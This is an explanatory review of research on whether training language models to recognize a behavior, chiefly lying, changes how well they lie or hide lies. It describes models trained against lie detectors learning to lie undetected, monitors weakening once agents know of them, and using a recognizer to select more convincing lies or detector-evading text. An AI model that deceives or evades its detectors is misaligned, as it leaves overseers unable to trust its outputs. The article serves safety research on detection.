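# Does training a model to recognize a behavior make it better at producing or hiding that behavior?

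## What it means to train a model to recognize a behavior

Recognition training teaches a language model to identify a property of a text or action, such as whether an answer is wrong, a request is harmful, or a statement is a lie. Developers use such models to grade other models' work. They also use them to flag users who seek to cause harm and AI agents that take dangerous actions (Martin and Roger, 2026, *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*). A model that judges text can usually also write it, using the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so training it to recognize a behavior could affect how it behaves.

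Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service model that can see each customer's order record. A customer asks whether a refund has gone out. The record shows that it has not, but the model replies that it went out yesterday. The retailer collects a few thousand conversations, some with false replies like this one, and its staff label each reply "lie" or "honest". It then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to give the right label. Afterwards, the retailer returns the model to customer service.

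Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest real experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about the models' own earlier replies. They then tested how well the models detected lies, but not how often or how well the models lied after the training.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a common definition of a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false. By this definition, a customer-service model that misread the record would be wrong but not lying. Because a model's beliefs are hard to check, some researchers use a definition that doesn't depend on them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, call a reply deceptive when the earlier conversation directly contradicts it.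 Their dataset of about 65,000 examples is much like the retailer's. Each example has some business facts, a question about them, a truthful reply and a deceptive one.

### Better, more often, or harder to catch

"Does the training make the model a better liar?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Capability is how well the model can lie when someone asks it to and it tries. To measure it, the retailer would tell the model to deceive, both before and after the training, and count how often readers without the order record believe the lies. Propensity is how often the model lies to ordinary customers when nobody has asked it to. Concealment means that the model still lies but a given detector catches fewer of the lies. Training could teach a model what makes a lie convincing without making it more inclined to lie, which would raise its capability but not its propensity.

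Propensity and concealment are easy to confuse because a count of caught lies reflects both. Suppose a model tells 100 lies in 10,000 replies and a detector flags 80 of them, but after training the detector flags only 20. The model might now tell 25 lies, with the detector still catching 80% of them, which would be an improvement. It might also still tell 100 lies but conceal them better, so that the detector catches only 20%. We can distinguish these cases only with a check that does not depend on the detector, such as comparing every reply with the order record.

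Whether a behavior is concealed also depends on the detector. Some detectors use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and fine-tuning changes those numbers. A detector fitted to the old activations might therefore start missing lies even if the model has become no better at lying. Cundy and Gleave avoid this problem by feeding the trained model's replies to the original model and running their detector on the original model's activations.

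### How training changes a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Your refund went out", the retailer's model might give "yesterday" a probability of 0.5 and "today" 0.2, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. To write, the system draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

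P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The weights determine all these probabilities, and training means adjusting the weights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on supplied answers. The developer gives the model a prompt and a target text, then computes a loss by adding up the negative log probability the model assigned to each target token. The loss is large when the model assigned the target a low probability. An algorithm then adjusts each trainable weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers normally mask the prompt so that only the response tokens count toward the loss.

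In the retailer's training data, the lies are in the prompt, as material to judge. Because the prompt is masked, the loss does not reward the model for making those lies more probable, so the model gets no direct practice at telling them. Any effect on its lying must be indirect, because the weights that change to improve the verdict also help compute replies to customers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no target text. The model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, samples its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert gives the usual objective, which in simplified notation is:

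maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here r(x, y) is the reward for output y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and over outputs that the policy π samples. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement, so a large β keeps the model close to π₀.

One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a verdict, with a reward of 1 for a right one and 0 for a wrong one, and gets six right. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The algorithm then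 raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. If all eight attempts get the same reward, each one gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### The forms of recognition training

The simplest form trains a single verdict token. The conversation t goes in, followed by a question q such as "Did you lie?", and the model must put its probability on the correct verdict v, here "lie" or "honest". The cross-entropy loss for one example is

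L = −log P(v | t, q)

If the reply was a lie and the model gives "lie" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39 (using natural logarithms), and it falls to 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. No other token contributes to the loss. Martin and Roger train Qwen3 models this way, with "1" and "0" as the verdicts. The model's score is the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of "1" and "0".

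This provides little training signal. When Martin and Roger combined 3,000 such examples with 200,000 ordinary instruction-following ones, the verdicts supplied 3,000 training tokens and the ordinary examples supplied roughly 800 million. When the two sets were mixed at random, the ordinary data swamped the verdicts, so Martin and Roger had to train on the verdicts first to keep their benefit. But the token count alone does not determine how much the model changes, because the loss on even one token adjusts every trainable layer.

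Martin and Roger train with LoRA, as do Hopkins and colleagues. This method freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. Martin and Roger add these matrices throughout the network, in all the attention and feed-forward layers. If the retailer removes the matrices before the model returns to customers, it gets the original model back exactly, and the answer to all three questions is "no change". The questions are only worth asking if the matrices stay in place or if the training altered the original weights.

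In a second form, the model writes a critique before its verdict. For the refund case, the target might read: "The record lists the refund as pending. The reply tells the customer it went out yesterday. Verdict: lie." In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues apply this kind of SFT to solutions to math problems. The model is given a problem and a proposed solution, and the loss is computed on every token of the critique and the final "Yes" or "No". Another model wrote many of the critiques with access to a reference solution, and the researchers kept those that reached the right verdict. To score a new solution, they sample 32 critiques and average the probability of "Yes".

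This form gives the model practice at writing, including writing down what is true, so it is easier to see how the training could change the model's other output. It also makes experiments harder to interpret. By default, Zhang and colleagues add a second term to the loss that trains the same model to write correct solutions. If such a model then solves more problems, the improvement can't be attributed to recognition training alone.

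RL can train a model to write critiques without supplying examples. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model a math question and one of its own earlier answers, let it reason, and reward it when its judgment matches the correctness label. The model gets no reward for solving the question, so this design tests whether judging improves solving more cleanly than the mixed design does. The two activities still aren't fully separate, because the update applies to all the reasoning before the verdict, and the model can solve the problem from scratch in that reasoning.

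The last form produces a number in place of words. A language model ends in an output layer that turns its final internal state into token probabilities. To build a reward model, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers typically remove that layer and add one that turns the same state into a single score. The usual training data are pairs of responses to one prompt, a preferred one and a rejected one, and the loss is

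L = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ is the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. With the honest refund reply at 1.2 and the lie at 0.2, the difference is 1, σ gives 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Only the gap between the scores counts. The standard recipe applies this loss to the output at the final token and, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out, discards the outputs at all the others. Variants exist: Lambert describes outcome reward models, which predict at each token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning.

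The new layer learns from this loss, and so does the network beneath it unless the developer freezes it. Without its old output layer, the model cannot generate replies to customers, so the retailer would have to put that layer back on the altered network or keep both layers. If the retailer freezes the network and trains only a small classifier, usually called a probe, on its activations, the model itself does not change. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector is a probe that uses logistic regression on activations from the middle of the network.

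### Training to detect, training against a detector, and telling a model about one

These three often share the label "training with a lie detector", and they put quite different pressures on a model.

When a model is trained to detect a behavior, it outputs a verdict, and the loss or reward depends on whether that verdict is accurate. Everything in the previous section is training of this kind.

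When a model is trained against a detector, it writes a reply to the customer, and the detector's verdict on that reply affects the reward. Cundy and Gleave score a truthful reply +1, a lie that the detector catches −1, and a lie that it misses +2, on the assumption that cheap human raters prefer a lie they have not noticed. Simulated raters choose between pairs of replies based on these scores, and they prefer an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The best policy under such rewards is to lie undetected. Whether models find that policy in practice depends on details such as the detector's accuracy and the strength of the KL penalty. The model being trained never has to judge whether a reply is a lie, so the results do not directly show what practice at judging would do.

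In the third case, a model is only given information: it reads in its prompt or training documents that a monitor exists or how it works. It isn't trained to give verdicts, and its reward doesn't depend on a detector. The information may still change its behavior. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites earlier work in which monitors became less reliable when agents knew about them.

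A project that trains a model to detect a behavior can turn into one that trains a model against a detector. *Introspective Oversight* trains for detection by adding an "observer" role to a model and teaching it to answer questions about what the model's ordinary assistant role did or will do. Because the two roles share weights, this training also changes the assistant, and the researchers limit the drift by pulling the assistant's output probabilities back toward their original values. They recommend against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since that would be training against a detector and could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

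### How to score a recognizer

Suppose the retailer's trained model scores nine new replies, with higher scores for replies that are more likely to be lies. The four lies get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The five honest replies get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the retailer flags everything above 0.5, it catches three of the four lies, a true positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five honest replies, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to 0% but also lowers the true positive rate to 50%.

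A low false positive rate matters a lot when lies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, the 0.5 threshold would catch about 75 of them and raise 1,980 false alarms.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest reply. The nine replies make 20 pairs of a lie and an honest reply, and the lie scores higher in 17, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If further training halved every score, the AUROC would stay at 0.85 but the 0.5 threshold would catch no lies, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC rather than accuracy because a model that ranks replies well can still have low accuracy if its threshold is badly placed.

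The choice of test replies matters at least as much as the choice of metric. Testing on conversations that the model did not see in training guards against memorization. But if those conversations are also all about refunds, a high score may only show that the model has learned how false refund claims tend to sound. A harder test holds out whole kinds of lie, such as false claims about stock or false denials that the model can look something up. When Hopkins and colleagues trained on half of their lie types, AUROC was 0.95 on those types and 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) similarly trains probes on lies that the model told under instruction and tests them on other kinds of lie.

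Even excellent recognition of a behavior is weak evidence about the three questions at the start. Answering them requires testing the model's own replies before and after training, preferably alongside a comparison model trained on the same conversations for a different task, such as labeling each one by product. Without that comparison, the retailer could not tell whether a change in lying came from learning to recognize lies or just from more fine-tuning on conversations that contain them.

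## How far judging and generating come apart

A model may be better or worse at judging answers than at writing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. It gives a rough idea of how much of a model's ability to judge could carry over to its writing through training. If the retailer's model makes false claims about refunds that it can recognize as false, it has information that it doesn't use when writing replies.

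### Measuring the gap

Subtracting a model's accuracy at writing answers from its accuracy at judging them can be misleading, because random guessing gets 50% on a judging test where half the answers are right, and close to nothing on a writing test. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly, then judges a balanced mix of right and wrong answers to the same questions with 60% accuracy. Judging appears to be 20 points ahead, but the model would show a 10-point lead even if it guessed every verdict.

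Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, correct for guessing. Their verification score is

U = (1 − α) · P(accept a right answer) + α · P(reject a wrong answer)

where α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. They then subtract the larger of α and 1 − α, which is what a judge would score by always giving the more common verdict. In the example this leaves 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. If only one proposed answer in ten were wrong, a judge that accepted everything would score 0.90, so a useful judge would have to beat that. The score also depends on which wrong answers the judge sees, since "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

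The correction removes the head start, but it doesn't put the two abilities on the same scale, because the corrected score can't exceed 0.5 on a balanced test. Without the correction, though, the gap can be badly misleading. Davidson and colleagues report uncorrected gaps in one comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. The smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, answered none of the factual questions correctly and scored 0.39 at judging, which is worse than guessing. Its uncorrected gap is therefore 39 points, larger than the full-size model's 28.

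Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure both abilities in the same units. They let a model's verdicts select among its own answers and define the gap as the accuracy gained:

gap = J(answers reweighted by the verdicts) − J(all answers)

Here J is the average score of the answers, which is the same as accuracy when each answer is either right or wrong. In most of their experiments, a model writes 128 answers to each question, judges each one once and discards those with low scores. In the example, 40 of every 100 answers are right. A judge that is correct 60% of the time on both right and wrong answers keeps 24 of the 40 right answers and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. Half of the answers it keeps are right, compared with 40% before, so the gap is 10 points.

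| Accuracy of the judge | Judging accuracy minus writing accuracy | Right answers among those kept | Gap by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10 points | 40% | 0 points |
| 60% | 20 points | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 points | 86% | 46 points |

A guessing judge now gets zero. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. This helps when comparing strong and weak models, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however well it judges. A gap of zero can occur because the verdicts are worthless or because the answers to each question are too similar for choosing between them to help.

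Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had already measured judgment by selection in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and they credit Alex Gray with the name "generator-discriminator gap". Their models wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers compared the average answer with the one the model scored as less likely to contain flaws. Because both answers were to the same question, a model got no credit for noticing that the question was hard.

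To test whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can also explain why, they measured critiques in a similar way, picking the answer whose critique a human found less serious after checking it. The models were better at judging answers than at writing them on every task they could do at all. Critiques were less useful than verdicts alone for summarization and for 3-SAT, a puzzle about setting variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. They were more useful than verdicts for addition and reading comprehension. On summarization, the gap between critiques and verdicts stayed about the same as models got larger.

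Saunders and colleagues suggest one reason why a model might be better at judging whether a summary is flawed than at explaining the flaws. The model may recognize a particular labeler's style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. That guess can be accurate, but it wouldn't help the model write a better summary. We also can't tell from their study how training a model to judge summaries affects its writing, because they trained each model on both tasks together.

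### Why checking might be easier than finding

The usual explanation for the gap comes from computational complexity. Anyone can check a proposed solution to a 3-SAT puzzle by reading through the clauses, but finding a solution may take a long search. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out a version of this argument for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

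A reasoning problem can be modeled as a network of statements, with an arrow from one statement to another wherever the second follows from the first. Solving the problem means finding a chain of arrows from the premises to the conclusion. Checking a proposed chain only requires confirming that each arrow exists, which a computer can do for all the arrows at once. This puts checking in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can also check a chain.

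Finding a chain is harder. If each statement needs only one earlier statement to support it, finding a chain means finding a route through a directed graph, which is as hard as any problem in the class NL. If some statements need several premises at once, the problem is P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists doubt that TC⁰ contains NL or P. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can find the chain in every such network in a single pass. Circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size can solve every problem in NL, so Feng and colleagues are mistaken in claiming that such circuits can't solve the route-finding problem. The result for fixed depth doesn't rely on that claim.

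The argument applies to only part of what language models do. It assumes that the judge sees the whole chain. A judge that sees only a final answer, such as "x = 7", may have to solve the problem to check it. The limit it establishes also applies only to a single pass through the network. A model that reasons in writing runs the network again for every token, so it can carry out a long search. Finally, the argument concerns the hardest cases of a problem. A trained model may have good shortcuts for the cases it usually gets, or may be unable to check even easy ones reliably.

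Song and colleagues found evidence for that last worry when they tested several families of models on math problems, before any training to follow instructions. The smaller models, including Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, solved some of the problems, but under nearly every method of judging, their verdicts did not help pick out the right answers. Larger models did show a gap. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used in pretraining. But even some medium-sized models, such as Llama-3 8B, had no positive gap when they simply chose between "Correct" and "Incorrect". So a small gap may be due to a poor way of asking for the verdict.

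Some questions are no easier to check than to answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. Assessing a proposal raises economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate. Simple facts are another example, since a model that doesn't know who wrote a book can't verify a proposed author by checking steps of reasoning.

### When the gap opens and closes for facts

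Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish factual gaps from computational ones and from aesthetic ones, where a model prefers prose it couldn't write. They suggest that judging a factual answer is easier than producing one because the model only has to choose between a couple of tokens, whereas to answer it has to produce the right sequence from its whole vocabulary.

Nobody knows how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so the researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They worded each fact ten different ways and fine-tuned eight open models on the resulting 1,500 sentences. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. After every pass through the data, the researchers asked each model to supply the missing half of each fact ("What is the cure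 for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. The training data contained neither kind of question.

Every model improved at judging first, and for a time the models judged well above chance but could produce almost none of the answers. With more passes the gap closed, sooner in the larger models. Only Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, kept a gap throughout training. The training loss fell smoothly the whole time, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap open or close.

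How much the models had learned during that early period is less clear. To check that they weren't accepting every pairing, the researchers asked about false ones, such as Hoibalbali and malaria. They used real diseases because a question about two unrelated invented names would have no definite answer. But a model could pass these tests after learning only that Hoibalbali goes with made-up diseases, not which one. Such a vague association may explain part of the early lead in judging.

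Later training could reopen the gap between judging and producing. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined slowly and leveled off. A gap that appears after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that judging has improved, because it can also appear when producing gets worse. In a further test, the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models began producing the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to judge, they accepted both.

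The pattern in GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models is consistent with these results. Davidson and colleagues asked the models about stock index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither answer nor judge answers about obscure or old events. For better-covered events they could judge but often not answer, and for the best-covered ones they could do both. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of scores that were off by a few points. A vague association would not have been enough to tell such close scores apart. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left the full-size model's accuracy at answering unchanged at 45% across the three topics, as expected if the difficulty is recalling a fact rather than working through a chain of steps.

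These results may also explain a conflict with earlier work. Song and colleagues found that most of their models had no gap on questions that require looking up a fact. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those models had already seen the facts often enough for the gap to close. This is plausible but hard to test, because we don't know how often the models saw each fact.

### Models that write what they cannot judge

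People generally need to understand something before they can produce an expert version of it. West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* that this relationship is reversed in language models. Because models learn by imitating expert text directly, they might learn to write it without being able to judge it.

"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human workers on 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, summarization, reading comprehension and common sense. In the writing task, human raters decided whether each response was acceptable. In the judging task, the model or person chose the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models wrote better than the humans but judged worse. The models judged worst when the wrong options were subtle. When picking the right summary of a news article, GPT-4 was correct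 every time if the alternatives were clearly off-topic but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong, while human accuracy stayed high. GPT-4 also wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

West and colleagues claim that a model judges less well than a person who writes equally well. Because the comparison is with humans, this paradox can hold even for a model that judges better than it writes, which is to say one with a positive generation-verification gap. In their image tests, the models that picked out the right image scored higher than the model that made the images, but the result still counted as support because people were better than the models at picking.

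A year later, Song and colleagues tested small models that could solve some math problems, but selecting answers by the models' own verdicts made them no more accurate. This is a stricter example of generating without being able to judge, because it compares a model's verdicts with its own answers. Larger models' verdicts did improve their accuracy, which suggests that the failure is not inherent in learning by imitation.

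### Models that reject their own answers

A model can also contradict itself. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, then answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. On some tasks, they asked the model for a right answer and a deliberately wrong one, and checked whether it could later tell which was which. On others, it had to choose between two texts in random order. They used these tests because a model that always said yes would look perfectly consistent if it were only asked whether its own answers were correct. Guessing gives 50% on either test.

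GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, ranging from 95% on trivia questions to 52% on a task in which it had to follow one instruction over a conflicting one. Consistency doesn't measure the gap between how well a model judges and how well it generates, because when its answer and verdict disagree, we don't know which is wrong, and the two can also agree when both are wrong.

To make a model's answers and verdicts more consistent, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it only on cases where the two agreed. The consistency of Alpaca-30B, an open model, rose from 60% to 93%. Its answer quality improved by 16% and its verdict accuracy by 6.3%, without any human labels. This is encouraging for the idea that judging can improve writing, but the model also trained directly on its own selected answers, so we can't tell whether practice at judging caused the improvement.

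Later work extended the comparison to answers that a model would seldom write. *RankAlign* (2025) argues that the probabilities a model assigns when generating and the scores it gives when judging should agree across all candidate answers. But a correct answer may be improbable just because people rarely say it. A model asked for a noble gas will write "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though a good judge would accept both.

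Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this. One version of their score for an answer y to a question x is

s = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

The second term is large for text that is common in any context, so subtracting it measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. They tested how well such scores separate responses that follow a set of instructions from responses that don't. For Gemma 2 9B before any training, the AUROC was 0.58 with the plain log probability and 0.81 with the correction. Much of the apparent disagreement between generating and judging therefore came from how common or how short the text was.

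Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to make the corrected writing scores rank answers in the same order as the model's own verdicts. On Python exercises, the AUROC of Gemma 4 31B's writing scores rose from 0.73 to 0.94, and its verdicts also became more accurate. But the training also used labeled examples, and fine-tuning on the labels alone reached 0.85. For a smaller Qwen model on the same exercises, fine-tuning on the labels alone did better than the full method. The researchers scored fixed sets of answers and did not show that the models generated better answers.

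### What could move from judging into writing

If a model's verdicts are better than guessing, they contain information that its average answer doesn't reflect, and training can use some of it. Song and colleagues show that if a model learns to imitate the answers its verdicts selected, its accuracy rises by at least the gap, minus any error in the imitation. In the earlier example, accuracy would rise from 40% to about 50%. When they repeated the process, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds in both large and small models, and the answers became less varied. This method can therefore improve a model only so far, and the gap may have closed partly because there were fewer different answers to choose from.

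Feng and colleagues also saw gaps shrink as writing improved. They had three small models answer math questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and trained them on the results. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on average, and the gap fell by 26 to 40%, depending on the dataset. However, the "judge" selected whichever answer it found most probable, rather than being asked for a verdict. Probability depends partly on how common and how short an answer is, as the noble gas example suggests.

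A model may be able to recognize some answers that it never gives. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models to each of about 1,700 factual questions. They also trained a probe on the models' activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe ranked answers better than the models' probabilities or true-or-false verdicts did, by a relative average of 40%. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it in any of its 1,000 samples. Choosing among the sampled answers can't help with those questions, because none of the samples is correct. Training that changes the model's probabilities might help, but Gekhman and colleagues did not try it. They also trained the probe on labeled answers to similar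 questions, so the model can't necessarily use what the probe finds without that help.

If a model's judgments are no better than guessing, using them to select among its answers won't make it more accurate. A model that is right 40% of the time will still be right 40% of the time. But recognition training can improve those judgments, because the labels usually come from outside the model. The retailer's staff check each reply against the order record, and their labels may teach the model to notice contradictions it used to miss. The gap between judging and generating measured before training reflects only what the model already knows, so it doesn't limit what the model can learn from the labels.

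All these studies measure correctness or quality rather than deception, but the same method would work for deception. The retailer could have the model write two false replies to a customer and pick the more convincing one, then test whether readers without the order record believe its picks more often than its average lie. If they do, the model is better at recognizing a good lie than at writing one, and training could make it a more capable liar. Otherwise, its judgment can't yet help it lie better.

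## How a model's judgments can change what it writes

A model's judgments can affect its writing in four ways. Two of them require a developer to take an extra step after the recognition training. In selection, the developer generates several drafts and keeps those that get the preferred verdict. In reward, the developer uses the verdicts as the signal for training a model that writes.

The other two routes could need only recognition training to work. Training on verdicts changes weights that the model also uses for writing. A model that practices reasoning before each verdict may also reason the same way when it writes an answer. If the retailer never connects its lie recognizer to the replies customers get, only these two routes matter, and only if the customer-service model keeps the trained weights.

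### Selection

Suppose that 10% of the model's drafts are lies, and that the recognizer flags 90% of lies and 10% of honest drafts. Out of 1,000 drafts, it flags 90 of the 100 lies and 90 of the 900 honest drafts. If the retailer sends only the 820 unflagged drafts, 10 of them (1.2%) are lies. Someone who wanted lies could use the same recognizer and keep the 180 flagged drafts instead, half of which are lies. Keeping only flagged drafts means generating about 5.6 drafts for each one kept, compared with 1.2 when keeping only unflagged drafts.

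Bayes' rule gives the general form:

p(text | property) = p(property | text) · p(text) / p(property)

Here p(text) is the probability that the model writes a given text, and p(property | text) is the probability that this text has the property, which is what a recognizer estimates. The denominator is the same for every text, so

p(text | property) ∝ p(property | text) · p(text)

We can sample from this distribution by drawing a text from the model and keeping it with probability p(property | text). A language model and a recognizer are therefore enough to generate text with the property.

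The odds that a draft is a lie start at 1 to 9. A lie goes unflagged 10% of the time and an honest draft 90% of the time, so the odds that an unflagged draft is a lie are one-ninth as high, at 1 to 81, which is a probability of 1.2%. This result depends on how many of the model's drafts are lies to begin with. On a kind of question where 90% of its drafts are lies, half of the unflagged drafts will still be lies.

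The filter keeps the drafts that the recognizer doesn't flag, some of which are lies. Before filtering, the recognizer catches 90% of lies, and the lies it misses make up 1.0% of all drafts. If the retailer replaces each flagged draft with a new one until one passes, such lies make up 1.2% of replies. The system then lies much less, but running the recognizer again on the replies that customers received would find none of the remaining lies, because they are all ones it missed the first time.

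Generating more drafts doesn't solve this. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that generate programs until one passes a set of tests. Resampling can't lower the chance that a wrong program passes, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing the developer uses. On a problem the model can't solve, each further attempt only gives another wrong program a chance to pass. When they accounted for the harm done by wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

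Adding language-model judges may not help either. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), more judges can make a system more likely to accept wrong answers if they miss the same errors. The paper also found that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often, so the retailer would have to remeasure the recognizer's error rates whenever it changed the model that writes the drafts.

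Selection alone doesn't change the model's weights. A developer can make the effect permanent by training the model to imitate the drafts it kept, as Song and colleagues did. If the imitation were perfect, the retailer's model would lie in 1.2% of its first drafts. A second round with the same recognizer would then change nothing, because every draft would pass.

### Selecting text that looks human

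*Real or Fake?* (Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration of selection with a trained recognizer. The researchers trained classifiers to tell human-written passages from passages that a language model had partly written. A classifier about the same size as the language model was right 92% of the time on books and 88% on news, where guessing gives 50%. Training let the classifier detect flaws that the language model's own probabilities did not reveal. When the researchers used those probabilities to score the passages, accuracy was only 57% on books and 51% on news.

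Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, then used such a classifier to improve the writing. They defined a new distribution over continuations of a passage:

P(text) = P₀(text) · exp(−E(text)) / Z

P₀ is the original language model. E, the "energy", is the classifier's score with its sign reversed, so human-looking text has low energy. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

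The exponential comes from how the classifier learns. Its training data contain equal numbers of human and machine continuations, and its score is its estimate of the log odds that a continuation is human. For an ideal classifier, those odds are P_human(text) / P₀(text). Multiplying P₀ by them gives P_human, so a perfect recognizer of human text would turn the language model into a perfect imitator of it. (The weight here is the odds rather than the probability in Bayes' rule because none of the drafts is actually human. The classifier corrects one source of text toward another.)

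A real classifier is imperfect, and nobody can add up all possible continuations to compute Z. The researchers therefore drew 10,000 continuations from the language model and picked one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−E). Human raters compared the selected text with ordinary output on 333 news passages. They preferred the selected text 56 to 60% of the time when the classifier could read a passage in both directions. When the classifier read only from left to right, they preferred it 53% of the time, which is too close to chance to show a real preference. A single language model with as many parameters as the generator and classifier combined did not clearly beat the original generator, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain.

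Bakhtin and colleagues also tested the selected text on a different detector, which they had trained on the output of other generators. This detector misclassified 17.8% of the original model's continuations as human writing, and 31.8% of the selected ones. Selecting text with one recognizer had made it harder for another to detect, even though the generator's weights had not changed. The models were small by current standards, and passing as human is different from lying undetected, but the same method could be used with a classifier trained to recognize any other property.

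If the generator writes poorly, a developer might need an impractical number of samples to find a good one. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues' models never wrote some correct answers in 1,000 attempts.

The classifier also worked well only on the kind of text the generator was likely to produce. It scored blocks of random text as more human than real text. This does little harm in selection, because the generator almost never writes random text. It is a bigger danger when training pushes a model toward whatever scores highest.

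### Reward

If a model is trained only to maximize a score, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). It would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

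The usual remedy is the KL penalty from the RL objective described earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used it to keep the output varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were valid. On tasks where raters judged only style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its formula is

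KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The sum over all outputs y is the average change in log probability across the outputs that the new policy π writes. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the retailer's filter keeps only the 82% of drafts that are unflagged, each becomes 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as probable as before, so the divergence is log 1.22, or 0.20. If it keeps only the flagged 18%, each becomes 5.6 times as probable, and the divergence is 1.71.

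With the penalty in place, the best policy has an exact formula:

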